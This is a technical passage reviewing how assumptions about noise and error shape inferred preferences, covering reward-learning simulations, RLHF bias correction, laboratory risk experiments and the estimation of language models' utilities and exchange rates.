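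Because no share can be negative and the shares must add up to the whole, some errors can go in only one direction. Suppose a risk-neutral person wants to put everything on the most promising event. Errors can only move money away from it, so the person's average answer will spread the money out. A researcher who assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions will conclude that the person is cautious.

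### Overestimating and underestimating rationality

Simulations in reward learning mostly concern the rationality parameter $\beta$. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) simulates people guiding a robot across a grid in which the colours of the cells determine the reward. The people can demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or stop the robot partway. The robot gets five pieces of feedback and updates its beliefs about 1,000 candidate rewards. The paper measures how much reward the robot loses by planning with its inferred reward instead of the true one.

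One study compared a robot that assumes $\beta=1$ with one that first estimates $\beta$ from feedback about four rewards it already knows. When people's feedback was very noisy, the robot that estimated $\beta$ did much better, and almost as well as one given the true value. Overestimating $\beta$ was much more harmful than underestimating it.

For example, suppose a robot assumes that route A is either 1 unit better or 1 unit worse than route B, and initially considers the two possibilities equally likely. Route A is in fact better, and a person compares the two routes five times.

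| Answers | Belief in the truth, assuming $\beta=0.2$ | Assuming $\beta=1$ | Assuming $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five right | 73% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| Two right, three wrong | 45% | 27% | 0.7% |

A robot that assumes too low a $\beta$ still reaches the right conclusion from five right answers, only less confidently. If it assumes too high a $\beta$ and three of the five answers are wrong, it becomes almost certain of something false. A person whose true $\beta$ is 1 gives at least three wrong answers out of five about one time in eight. Ghosal and colleagues prove general versions of both points. If a person never errs, the true reward is among those that fit best, whatever $\beta$ the robot assumes. But if the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises.

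This is compatible with the theorem that a wrong temperature is harmless, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and these robots had only five pieces of feedback. But the advice to err toward a low $\beta$ assumes that the robot starts without a strong prior, since a low $\beta$ makes a misleading prior harder to overturn. A low $\beta$ can also cause problems when the robot chooses which kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, people compared routes very reliably but demonstrated them badly, and the robot chose poorly because the default of $\beta=1$ underestimated how reliable the comparisons were.

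Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, which no value of $\beta$ describes correctly. Estimating $\beta$ helped when people were short-sighted or cared only about the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. With optimistic people, the best $\beta$ differed from one reward to another, so an estimate based on known rewards didn't carry over to new ones. When people were extremely short-sighted, the logit model fitted their behaviour closely and the best $\beta$ was nearly the same for every reward, but the robot still did worse than one whose model included the bias. Almost every candidate reward fitted the behaviour equally well, so the robot couldn't use the feedback to distinguish between them.

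### A short-sighted agent treated as a noisy one

A year earlier, Chan and colleagues studied how much inference suffers when biased people are treated as merely noisy. They simulated several biases in 20 small random environments, each with 64 candidate rewards, and measured the probability that the inference gave to the true one. Assuming a Boltzmann chooser with $\beta=10$ could be worse than ignoring the behaviour entirely. Ignoring it leaves the true reward with a probability of 1 in 64, but a confident inference from a wrong model can give it far less.

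An agent on a grid can go for a small reward nearby or a larger one further away, but it plans only four steps ahead. The larger reward is more than four steps away, so the agent takes the small one. An observer who assumes the agent is far-sighted but noisy concludes that it values the nearby reward almost as much as the distant one. More observations of the same behaviour would strengthen this conclusion, because the agent's error isn't random.

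Part of the damage may come from the high $\beta$, which made mistakes improbable under the model. Ghosal and colleagues later found that estimating $\beta$ recovers some of the loss with short-sighted people. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually beat the Boltzmann assumption. So did assuming that an agent discounts the future heavily when it actually plans only a few steps ahead, or the reverse.

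Biased behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour if the observer models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they valued, so the observer learned almost nothing about their values. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged between two cars otherwise, so an observer who knew how far ahead they planned learned something about what they valued.

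### A different rationality parameter for each comparison

These grid and driving studies treat bias as a property of the person or of the type of feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each comparison its own $\beta$ when training a reward model for a language model. Another language model estimates the probability that the preferred response reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first number mentioned. The higher this probability, the lower the $\beta$, and the less the comparison influences the reward.

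The test used about 29,000 questions designed to provoke such biases, with simulated human labels. For each question, three labels were for a biased answer and one was for a sound answer. After training with a separate $\beta$ for each comparison, the language model chose the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. When every comparison had the same $\beta$, or a random one, the model chose the sound answer about 1.7% of the time.

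It isn't surprising that a single $\beta$ failed. Let $d$ be the reward of the sound answer minus that of the biased one, and let $\beta_s$ and $\beta_b$ be the parameters for labels that prefer the sound and the biased answer. The fit maximises

$$\ln\sigma(\beta_s d)+3\ln\sigma(-\beta_b d)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. At $d=0$, the slope of this expression is $(\beta_s-3\beta_b)/2$, so the sound answer gets the higher reward only if $\beta_s$ is more than three times $\beta_b$. With a single $\beta$, the biased majority always wins. With five biased labels for each sound one, $\beta_s$ must be more than five times as large, and the success rate in the simulations fell to 53.5%. With equal numbers of both, it was 82.7%.

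The method's success therefore depends on how well the judge recognises biases. For the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the rate of sound answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed $\beta$. For the four types that it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one percentage point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge on types that it systematically got wrong. This adds outside knowledge about errors rather than learning about them from the choices. The simulated labels contained exactly the biases that the judge was checking for, so the results don't show how well the method would work with real raters, whose biases fit less neatly into categories.

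### The wrong link function

Two recent simulations vary the link function. In *Sign-SZPO*, simulated robots learn to move from comparisons between pairs of runs. The true link is either logistic or linear. Three of the five algorithms always assume that it is logistic, but Sign-SZPO does not. It changes the robot's control program slightly at random, uses comparisons to determine whether the new version is better, and moves in that direction if it is or in the opposite direction if it isn't. ZPG searches similarly, but it uses the assumed link to work out how much better the new version is and adjusts its step size to match. The table gives the average total reward after training on two standard tasks.

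| Algorithm | Assumes a logistic link | HalfCheetah, logistic truth | HalfCheetah, linear truth | Hopper, logistic truth | Hopper, linear truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | no | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | yes | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | yes | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model | yes | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | no | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

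Sign-SZPO and ZPG make the most informative comparison because they search in similar ways. ZPG did slightly better when its assumption was correct. Under the linear link, it lost 388 points on one task and 248 on the other, while Sign-SZPO lost fewer than 50 on each. ZPG still learned to move well, because assuming the wrong link gives the wrong size of improvement but usually the right direction. The other rows are harder to interpret. The evolution strategy, which keeps whichever version of the program wins a comparison, assumes no link, yet it lost 415 points on Hopper. Changing the link also changes how much information the answers contain, so misspecification isn't the only possible reason for a drop.

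Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, measured the errors in the fitted scores directly. They simulated 101 items and compared each pair once. The outcome depends on the items' scores and on three covariates, which are features of the particular comparison, such as which team is playing at home. Both the true model and the fitted one give one covariate a weight of exactly 1, which fixes the scale. These are the average scores from a Bradley-Terry fit over 1,000 repetitions:

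| True noise | Item with a true score of 0.23 | Item with a true score of 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as the fit assumes | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Normal | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Logistic with a smaller spread | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Skewed, with two peaks | 0.34 | 0.68 |

All three wrong assumptions inflate the scores by roughly 35% to 50%. In the third row, the curve is otherwise correct, so the error comes entirely from its scale, the temperature. This error matters because one weight is fixed, as when a researcher fixes the value of a dollar, and the other numbers therefore cannot compensate for it. The ratio between the two scores stays close to its true value of 2 in every row, so a researcher comparing the items with each other would be misled very little. But expressing the scores in units of the fixed covariate would give values that are wrong by a third or more.

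The weights of the other two covariates showed almost no error under any noise. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because many comparisons contribute to each weight, but the simulation's settings offer a simpler explanation. They built the fixed covariate from half of one of these covariates minus half of the other, plus independent variation, and the true weights of the two are −0.5 and 0.5 respectively. Each one's direct effect therefore exactly cancels its effect through the fixed covariate, so neither has any overall influence on the outcomes, and a fit with the wrong noise will still show this. With other weights, the exaggeration that affects the scores should affect the covariates' weights too, and more data wouldn't remove it.

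The paper's own method does not assume a particular noise distribution, and its average errors were close to zero in all three wrongly specified cases. It needs a covariate that varies continuously over a wide range and affects the outcome in a known direction. In a study of preferences, this could be a price attached to each option. The method also needs a lot of data. With normal noise and one comparison per pair, the estimates for the item with a true score of 0.46 had a standard deviation of 0.28, so the error in a single study could easily be larger than the average error of the Bradley-Terry fit.

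## Laboratory experiments with people

Simulated choosers follow whatever noise process the researcher writes for them. Economists have studied how real people err mostly by asking them to choose between gambles and paying them according to one of their choices. Many of these experiments tested expected utility theory, and the results depended on what the researchers assumed about mistakes.

### The same question, a different answer

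Wilcox lists six experiments, published between 1989 and 2001, in which people chose between the same pair of gambles more than once. They often changed their answers, sometimes within a few minutes, so a theory without noise cannot describe their choices.

Repeating a question shows that there is noise, but not what kind. Suppose people change their answers to a quarter of the repeated questions. They might have a firm preference on every question and choose against it about 15% of the time. Or they might be indifferent on half of the questions, where they choose at random, and never make a mistake on the other half.

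In three of the six experiments, people chose the safer gamble more often as they repeated the task. Wilcox thinks this probably reflects a small fall in noise. If most people prefer the safer gamble but sometimes pick the other one by mistake, fewer mistakes mean more safe choices. A researcher who ignored noise would conclude that the experiment had made people more cautious.

### How the error model decides whether expected utility fails

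Carbone and Hey compared two papers from 1994 that made different assumptions about errors. Hey and Orme added normally distributed errors to the difference in utility between the options, so that people err more often when the options are close in value. Harless and Camerer assumed the same error rate for every question.

The difference matters for the best-known evidence against expected utility, which economists call the common ratio effect. As described earlier, many people choose 8 dollars for sure over an 80% chance of 10 dollars, but choose a 20% chance of 10 dollars over a 25% chance of 8 dollars. The chances of winning in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so the gap in expected utility is also a quarter as large.

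Suppose 80% of people choose the 8-dollar option in the first pair and 60% choose it in the second. With a constant error rate, expected utility predicts that the two rates will be equal, because the same people prefer the 8-dollar option in both pairs and they err equally often, so the data contradict the theory. With normally distributed errors and the same utilities for everyone, the smaller gap in the second pair leads to more mistakes. Expected utility then predicts a rate of 58% in that pair, which is close enough to 60% that the same data don't contradict it.

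Whether each person's two answers, taken together, count against expected utility still depends on the error model. With a constant error rate, expected utility implies that the two inconsistent patterns (8 dollars then 10, and 10 then 8) are equally common, whatever share of people prefer the 8-dollar option. With normal errors, people who prefer the 8-dollar option err more often in the second pair, so expected utility predicts more of the first pattern than the second if most people prefer that option.

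Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that additive errors are a questionable way to add noise to expected utility, because giving each gamble its own independent error produces preferences that violate the theory on practically every trial. They consider it more natural to let the utility of money vary between trials, as in a random parameter model. Under that model the two rates must again be equal, because on any given trial the 8-dollar option is better in both pairs or in neither.

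### Asking for valuations instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, argued that the common ratio effect reveals little about people's preferences without strong assumptions about noise. They asked 900 people online for valuations instead. In tasks of this kind, a person might say what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of $30, and then what amount, won with a 40% chance, is as good as a 32% chance of $30. Under expected utility, the two amounts should be the same. McGranaghan and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference.

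Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that valuations need assumptions about noise too. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of money and, without errors, they would answer $19.20 in both tasks. If the errors in the first task have a standard deviation of 0.5 units of utility, the average answer is $19.45 in the first task and $20.76 in the second. Errors matter more in the second task because winning is less likely and the utilities at stake are only 40% as large, and converting utility back into money enlarges upward errors more than downward ones. With errors like these, the bias would create a common ratio effect rather than hide one, so it wouldn't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found none. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that less restricted errors can produce any pair of average valuations. Counting how often the first answer exceeds the second avoids the problem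 with averages, but it requires the errors in the two tasks to be symmetric and not correlated in certain ways.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to keep the choices and use a stricter test. They count a common ratio effect only if the majority chooses the 8-dollar option in the first pair and the 10-dollar option in the second. Blavatskyy and colleagues surveyed 143 experiments, of which 78% were consistent with the effect. By the stricter test, 41% show it and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' choice data, 10% of cases show the effect by the stricter test and 10% show the reverse. Echenique and Tserenjigmid suggest that earlier researchers had mostly used gambles that tend to produce the effect.

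The majority test works for one person with additive errors, because dividing a utility gap by four never changes its sign. It is less reliable for groups. Suppose 60% of people prefer the 8-dollar option by 2 units in the first pair, 40% prefer the 10-dollar option by 6, and everyone has logistic errors with $\beta=1$. Then 53% choose the 8-dollar option in the first pair and 45% in the second. These choices pass the stricter test for a common ratio effect, even though everyone maximises expected utility with noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that group data are useful only if people share some preferences. Noise alone can also make the test give the wrong answer for a single person, as in Bhatia and Loomes's simulation, where the weight given to probabilities varied from trial to trial.

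The evidence for a general common ratio preference is therefore weaker than one would expect from the number of positive studies, but this doesn't show that expected utility is correct. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues later mapped preferences over a wider range of gambles and reported patterns that contradict the leading alternatives to expected utility.

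### Options that nobody should prefer

Loomes and Sugden used dominated options to test noise models. A dominated option is worse than the alternative for anyone who prefers more money to less. For example, a 30% chance of $20 dominates a 25% chance of $20.

Suppose a person values gambles at their average payoff and chooses a 25% chance of $20 over a sure $4 70% of the time. These options differ in value by one dollar, as do a 30% and a 25% chance of $20, so if the errors are additive, this person should choose the plainly worse gamble 30% of the time. A random parameter model predicts that they never will. According to Bhatia and Loomes, people do sometimes choose dominated options, but much less often than additive errors alone imply.

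Trembles fix the random parameter model, as described earlier, but they make the additive model worse, because it already predicts too many violations of dominance. The additive model needs less noise when one option is obviously better. People may make fewer errors on these questions than on harder ones because they notice the dominance and don't bother to weigh up the gambles.

In 2002, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden compared three models: additive normal errors with trembles (a small chance of answering at random), additive normal errors without them, and random preferences with trembles. Trembles keep a few blunders from deciding such a comparison. Suppose the utility gap between two options is four times the standard deviation of the noise. The probability that a person picks the worse option is about 1 in 30,000 with normal errors alone, but about 1 in 100 if 2% of answers are random. Without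 trembles, one such answer can raise the noise estimate for every question.

### One set of choices, several risk attitudes

Drichoutis and Lusk (2014), in *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk*, measured how much the estimates change when only the error model changes. They gave 100 students at the University of Ioannina in Greece a standard list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. The safer gamble paid €2.00 or €1.60, and the riskier one paid €3.85 or €0.10. The chance of the higher payoff was the same for both gambles and rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A second list multiplied all payoffs by five. The researchers dropped sixteen students who chose a certain €2.00 over a certain €3.85 in the last row, which left 84 people and 1,680 choices.

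They fitted these choices with expected utility and with rank-dependent utility, which also allows for people distorting probabilities. The parameter $\gamma$ controls the distortion. There is none at $\gamma = 1$, but people greatly overweight small probabilities at 0.4 and practically ignore any probability below 20% at 3.3. The error models were additive errors, Wilcox's contextual utility (which rescales the utility gaps), and a "Luce error" in which the odds depend on the ratio of the two utilities instead of the difference. The last column of the table gives the sure amount that each rank-dependent fit implies is as good as a 10% chance of €10.

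| Error model | Risk aversion, expected utility | Risk aversion, rank-dependent | $\gamma$ | Value of a 10% chance of €10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, normal | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.91 | €0.02 |
| Additive, logistic | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.90 | €0.03 |
| Contextual, normal | 0.58 | −0.04 | 3.35 | under €0.01 |
| Contextual, logistic | 0.60 | −0.02 | 3.28 | under €0.01 |
| Luce error | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.37 | €3.15 |

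The error model makes little difference under expected utility. But under rank-dependent utility, changing it shifts the curvature of the utility function from clearly risk averse to clearly risk seeking, and the value of the 10% chance from less than a cent to more than three euros.

The design helps explain this. In all ten fits, a person without noise would switch to the riskier gamble when the chance of the higher payoff is between 66% and 73%. That switching point determines risk aversion under expected utility, but under rank-dependent utility many combinations of risk aversion and $\gamma$ produce the same point. Multiplying all payoffs by five doesn't narrow these down, because with this utility function the switching point stays the same. The two parameters can be separated only by how quickly the choice rates change from row to row and between the two lists, and what those changes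 imply about the parameters depends on the error model.

Drichoutis and Lusk then left out one person at a time, refitted each model to the others, and measured how well it predicted the missing person's choices. The best predictor was a mixture with contextual utility and normal errors. It attributed 32% of choices to expected utility with a risk aversion of 0.41, and the rest to rank-dependent utility with strong overweighting of small probabilities. On average, it gave a probability of 65.7% to the choices people made, only slightly more than the 65.6% from the rank-dependent model with Luce errors, a model that implies very different risk aversion. The mixture scored best on one standard measure of fit, and the rank-dependent model with Luce errors scored best on another.

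Assuming that everyone follows the same theory can have a similar effect. *Choice Under Uncertainty in Developing Countries* (Harrison, Humphrey and Verschoor, 2005) analysed eight choices by each of 531 people in India, Ethiopia and Uganda. Expected utility and prospect theory led to similar conclusions about risk aversion when each was fitted separately to all the data. When each theory was allowed to explain only part of the data, the choices that fitted expected utility implied risk aversion and those that fitted prospect theory implied risk seeking.

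### Cautious people and careless people

Several studies had found that people with lower cognitive ability are more risk averse. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, suspected that these people's choices were only noisier, and that the layout of the questions made the noise look like risk aversion.

The experiment used two lists of ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. Each gamble has two equally likely payoffs. In the early-switch list, the safer gamble pays 30 or 50 Danish kroner, and the riskier one pays 5 kroner or an amount that rises from 60 in the first row to 220 in the last. In the late-switch list, the safer gamble pays 25 or 45, and the riskier one pays 2 or an amount that rises from 40 to 215. People start with the safer gamble and switch when the riskier one becomes attractive enough.

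A person with a risk aversion of 0.25, about the average in this sample, would make three safe choices in the early-switch list and seven in the late-switch list. If the same person answers 20% of the questions at random, the expected numbers are 3.4 and 6.6, because random answers pull the count towards five. A careless person therefore looks more cautious than a careful person with the same preferences in the early-switch list, and less cautious in the late-switch list.

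Andersson and colleagues tested this on a random sample of Danish adults. In their online experiments, 2,334 people completed the early-switch list in 2008, and 1,396 of them completed the late-switch list a year later. Participants also took a 20-question test on completing patterns of symbols. The researchers dropped anyone who chose the same side in every row. In the early-switch list, people with higher test scores tended to make fewer safe choices (a correlation of −0.07 among 1,756 people). In the late-switch list, they tended to make more (0.11 among 1,142 people). The signs were also opposite among the 905 people who remained in both samples, so differences between the samples don't explain the reversal. Both correlations are small but statistically significant, and a stable link between ability and risk aversion could not produce opposite signs.

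In a later paper, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, asked whether better statistics could remove the bias. They fitted a random parameter model with trembles and estimated how much risk aversion changes with each extra correct answer on the test:

| Choices used | Same noise for everyone | Noise depends on personal traits |
|---|---|---|
| Early-switch list | −0.0148 | −0.0130 |
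| Late-switch list | 0.0011 | 0.0016 |
| Both lists | −0.0088 | −0.0065 |

Using both lists reduces the apparent effect of ability, and letting the noise depend on traits such as ability, age and education reduces it further. With both corrections, the effect is no longer statistically significant. But the second correction lowers the estimate for both lists by only about a quarter, from a value that was barely significant, so a small real effect remains possible. The link between ability and noise is much clearer, with each extra correct answer associated with a fall of about 1.8 percentage points in the share of random answers. Allowing for noise can also strengthen a relationship. The estimated tendency of older people to be less risk averse becomes clearer, apparently because their more frequent random answers had obscured it.

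In 2017, Bruner tested whether risk aversion reduces errors. He measured risk aversion by counting how often each of 106 people chose a sure $5 over gambles that became steadily better. He then offered them pairs of gambles with the same average payoff but different risk, where any risk-averse person should choose the safer one. The more risk averse people seemed, the fewer errors they made. Random parameter models predict this because, in these models, a very risk-averse person rarely draws a preference for the riskier gamble.

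Andersson and colleagues object that errors also distort the measure of risk aversion, so the causation could run the other way. They say that errors cause risk aversion to be overestimated, but that would make noisy people look more risk averse, the opposite of what Bruner found. In lists like his, errors should cause it to be underestimated. For example, a person who would make seven safe choices out of ten without errors makes only 6.6 on average if 20% of the answers are random. Noisy people then look less risk averse, which would produce Bruner's correlation even if risk aversion had no effect on errors.

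### What the corrections cost, and which carry over

Repeated trials let a researcher estimate how noisy each answer is instead of assuming it. They are hard to run with people, who get tired, remember their answers and change with practice. Wilcox shows that even 100 choices per person can be too few. Using the design of Hey and Orme's experiment, he simulated people with stable preferences, fitted a model to 100 choices from each, and predicted how often each person would choose the safer gamble in 50 new pairs. The true choice probabilities would have explained 60 to 70% of the differences between people, but the fitted ones explained barely 10%. Counting each person's safe choices among the original 100 gave better predictions, even when the fitted model was the one that had generated the choices.

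This correction also works well for a language model. A researcher can start a fresh conversation for every question, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. With ten thousand answers to one question, the standard error of a 75% choice rate is about 0.4 percentage points. But this precision applies only to one wording, and many noise models still fit the same choice rate. Researchers usually learn more by using the extra queries for new pairs and new wordings.

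Random answers bias the results when a chooser's switching point is far from the middle of a list, and balanced menus reduce this bias. But the researcher can balance a menu perfectly only by knowing the preferences in advance, and people with different preferences need different menus. This is easier with a language model, because the researcher can run a short pilot to find where it switches and then centre a new list on that point. Balance cancels only errors that are equally likely in both directions, so the researcher has to check for position bias separately.

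Experimenters can easily check for trembles by including some questions with a dominated option, but these questions reveal almost nothing about what a person values, and each takes the place of a more informative one. This drawback is negligible with a language model. If the model makes no errors on 1,000 such questions, the share of random answers on them is probably below 0.6%, though it may be higher on difficult questions. A model may also have learned to recognise textbook examples of dominance, so new examples with unfamiliar goods would make a better test.

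Researchers can also let the noise differ between people, as Andersson and colleagues did, and between problems. This prevents them from mistaking a difference in noise for a difference in values, but it requires more choices from each person and makes the estimates less precise. But if the noise may take any form, Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out, expected utility is consistent with such a wide range of choice rates that a test can hardly reject it. Researchers can collect enough data from language models to estimate a separate noise level for each model, topic and prompt format. They still have to assume that something stays the same across these, such as the utility of an extra dollar, because otherwise they can't distinguish a larger utility gap from a lower noise level.

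Out-of-sample comparison guards against models that fit well only because they have many parameters. The researcher must set some choices aside for testing, which leaves few for fitting when each person makes only 20. The comparison can also fail to settle which model is right, since two models with very different implications can predict almost equally well, as in the Greek data. Wilcox's simulations show that even the true model predicts badly when it is fitted to too few choices, so poor predictions don't prove that a model is wrong. With a language model, the researcher can collect as many choices as needed and hold out whole kinds of question. For example, the researcher could fit the noise models to choices between amounts of money and lives, then test them on choices between lotteries. This test is more demanding than holding out random pairs from the same list, where models with different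 utilities may make nearly the same predictions.

Response times help when the noise may be lopsided, as in the earlier example of a model that usually preferred the kayak slightly but occasionally preferred the horse by much more, so that the majority and the average utility disagreed. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) showed that response times can rule out such cases if people answer faster when the gap they perceive is larger. Let $V$ be the perceived gap in favour of the kayak on one occasion. Its average can be written as

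$$E[V]=\int_0^\infty \big[P(V>z)-P(V<-z)\big]\,dz$$

Answers with a gap larger than $z$ are those that arrive before some cut-off time. So if the kayak has more answers than the horse by every cut-off time, the expression in brackets is never negative, and the average gap must favour the kayak or be zero. This holds whatever the shape of the noise. In the example, the horse answers would arrive first, so the kayak would be behind at the early cut-off times and the researcher could not conclude that the chooser values the kayak more.

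The method needs accurate timing, many repetitions of each question and a stable relation between speed and the size of the utility gap. It doesn't carry over directly to language models. A model that answers with a single letter does about the same amount of computation for easy and hard choices, and the delay a user sees depends largely on the server. The length of the reasoning before an answer might serve as a substitute, but a researcher would first have to show that the reasoning gets shorter as the utility gap grows. One could test this with choices between different amounts of the same good, where the order of the gaps is known.

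## Estimates of language models' values that assume one noise model

Drichoutis and Lusk fitted several error models to the same choices and got very different estimates of attitudes to risk. Mazeika and colleagues used a single noise model, a probit model with a separate variance for each outcome, for their main results on language models. They concluded that larger models have more coherent values, and that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

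### From forced choices to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues start with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often. They fit a mean and a variance for each outcome, then look for new pairs whose fitted means are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few questions. They ask the language model about some of these pairs, refit the means and variances, and repeat. In an optional last step, they find pairs they never asked about where the fitted model gives one outcome a high probability of being preferred. They add these predictions to the data as if they were the language model's answers, and fit once more.

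For exchange rates, each outcome is a quantity of some good, such as a number of people from one country saved from terminal illness. The researchers fit a mean utility for each quantity separately, then fit a curve to the means for each good:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

They drop any good whose means lie too far from its curve. Setting two curves equal gives the number $M$ of units of Y that are worth as much as $N$ units of X:

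$$M=\exp\left(\frac{a_X\ln N+b_X-b_Y}{a_Y}\right)$$

This method implies that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also implies that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The noise model converts choice rates into utilities, but it also influences which questions the researchers ask, and in the optional step some of the answers come from it. The fitted variances also affect the slopes of the curves. Suppose a model chooses to save ten people over one 99% of the time within each of two countries, but the fitted spread is twice as large for outcomes in country X as for those in Y. The slope for X is then also twice as large, so each life in X is worth ten times as many lives in Y when ten lives in X are at stake as when one is, even though the model's choice rates within the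 two countries are the same.

### What averaging over both orders does to the gaps

Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and average the two choice rates before fitting. Averaging keeps position bias from deciding which option wins, but it can badly distort the size of the utility gaps. Suppose a model follows a logit rule and adds 4 to the utility of whichever option comes first. The table shows the results when it prefers X to Y by 2 units and by 6.

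| True gap | X chosen when listed first | X chosen when listed second | Average | Gap inferred from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 11.9% | 55.8% | 0.23 |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 2.76 |

The larger gap is three times the smaller one, but after averaging it looks about twelve times as large, or about eleven times with a probit fit to the same averages. Averaging turns the logistic curve into one that is nearly flat around zero, so small gaps almost disappear. The preferred option still wins more than half the time, however large the bias, so the ranking stays the same.

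Averaging the answers can make an estimated exchange rate too low or too high. If the gap of 6 is for saving ten lives over one and the gap of 2 is for saving a life in X over one in Y, the true rate is 2.15 lives in Y for one in X, but the averaged answers give 1.22. If instead the gap of 2 is for saving two lives over one and the gap of 6 is for saving a life in X over one in Y, the true rate is 8, but the averaged answers give nearly 3,500. A fit to many pairs would give a rate between such extremes, depending on which pairs the researchers asked about most.

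Averaging the log odds instead of the rates would remove the bias exactly, because the average of $d+4$ and $d-4$ is $d$. But with ten answers in each order, a rate of 99.8% usually gives ten out of ten, which has infinite log odds. The researcher can avoid this problem by estimating the position bias as a separate term, using many questions at once. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) does this, and finds that the bias mostly affects choices between options that are close in utility. Its estimate is an average over menus, though, and the bias varies between them, so a single term may not be enough.

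Another remedy works even if the bias differs between questions. The researcher pairs each answer in one order with an answer to the same question in the other order, and keeps only the pairs in which the model chose the same option both times. Among these pairs, the log odds of X over Y are exactly $2d$. This method can discard most of the data. With a true gap of 2 and a bias of 4, the researcher keeps only 12% of the pairs.

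Position bias can be large in practice. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines experiments on whether language models prefer text written by language models. Across 27 runs, the order of the texts decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Leaving these items out changed the share of choices for model-written text by 14.5 percentage points on average, and by 42 points in one case. The bias also varied between two runs of the same comparison on the same day, in which GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% and then 49% of the time.

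### Does a locked answer mean indifference?

Averaging a model's answers over both orders of the options does no harm if the model picks the same letter in both orders only when it is indifferent, which is how Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers. But a constant position bias would also make a model pick the same letter in both orders whenever the utility gap between the options is smaller than the bias. This would explain why GPT-4o did so when choosing between $3,000 and a car. Averaging improved predictions of held-out choices, but it should do so whether these answers express indifference or hide a weak preference, so the improvement doesn't show which interpretation is right.

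Changing one option slightly could help test whether GPT-4o is indifferent when it answers A in both orders. If it is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, and prefers $3,500 to $3,000, it should prefer $3,500 to the car. If it still answers A in both orders when comparing $3,500 with the car, it has a preference in at least one of the two comparisons with the car that its answers don't reveal.

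Won and colleagues compared the number of locked dilemmas, where a model's majority letter is the same in both orders, with the number expected from random answers. With 20 answers in each order, a model that picks letters at random locks on about 34% of dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.8 locked on 11 of 18 dilemmas and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 18, both significantly more than chance. Claude Sonnet 5 locked on 9, which chance could explain. This rules out random answers for Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but a model that is indifferent between the options might also settle on one letter.

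The change in DeepSeek's answers is harder to explain as indifference. When Won and colleagues used a different client and allowed DeepSeek to reason, the share of locked dilemmas fell from 100% to 22%, and the index of how lopsided its choices were rose from 0.06 to 0.63. They recommend reporting the share of locked answers alongside any measure of how strongly a model prefers one side. Comparing which side two models favor is safer, because a fully locked model averages to 50% and so cannot appear to favor the opposite side from another model.

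### More coherent, or only less noisy?

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models and found that the larger ones chose more confidently and had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. Fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues interpret these results as value systems emerging with scale.

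All three measures would also improve if larger models had the same utilities as smaller ones and were simply less noisy. Suppose three options have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and only the rationality parameter $\beta$ of a logit model changes:

| $\beta$ | Average rate of choosing the better option | Chance of a cycle, asking about each pair once | Majority of ten answers matches the true ranking |
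|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 23% | 73% of pairs |
| 1 | 78% | 13% | 96% of pairs |
| 3 | 97% | 0.4% | nearly all |

The choosers in the first and last rows have exactly the same preferences. By these measures, though, the first looks almost incoherent, since random answers would produce cycles 25% of the time.

Less position bias would have a similar effect. Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rarer in larger models. In the earlier example, removing the bias of 4 would raise the averaged choice rate for a gap of 2 from 56% to 88%, even though the model's values would not change.

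Noise could also explain part of the finding that larger models have more similar utilities. If two models had identical utilities, but random error made up 30% of the variance in each set of estimates, the two sets would have a correlation of only 0.7. If the estimates for larger models contain less error, those models would look more alike even if their true utilities were no more similar.

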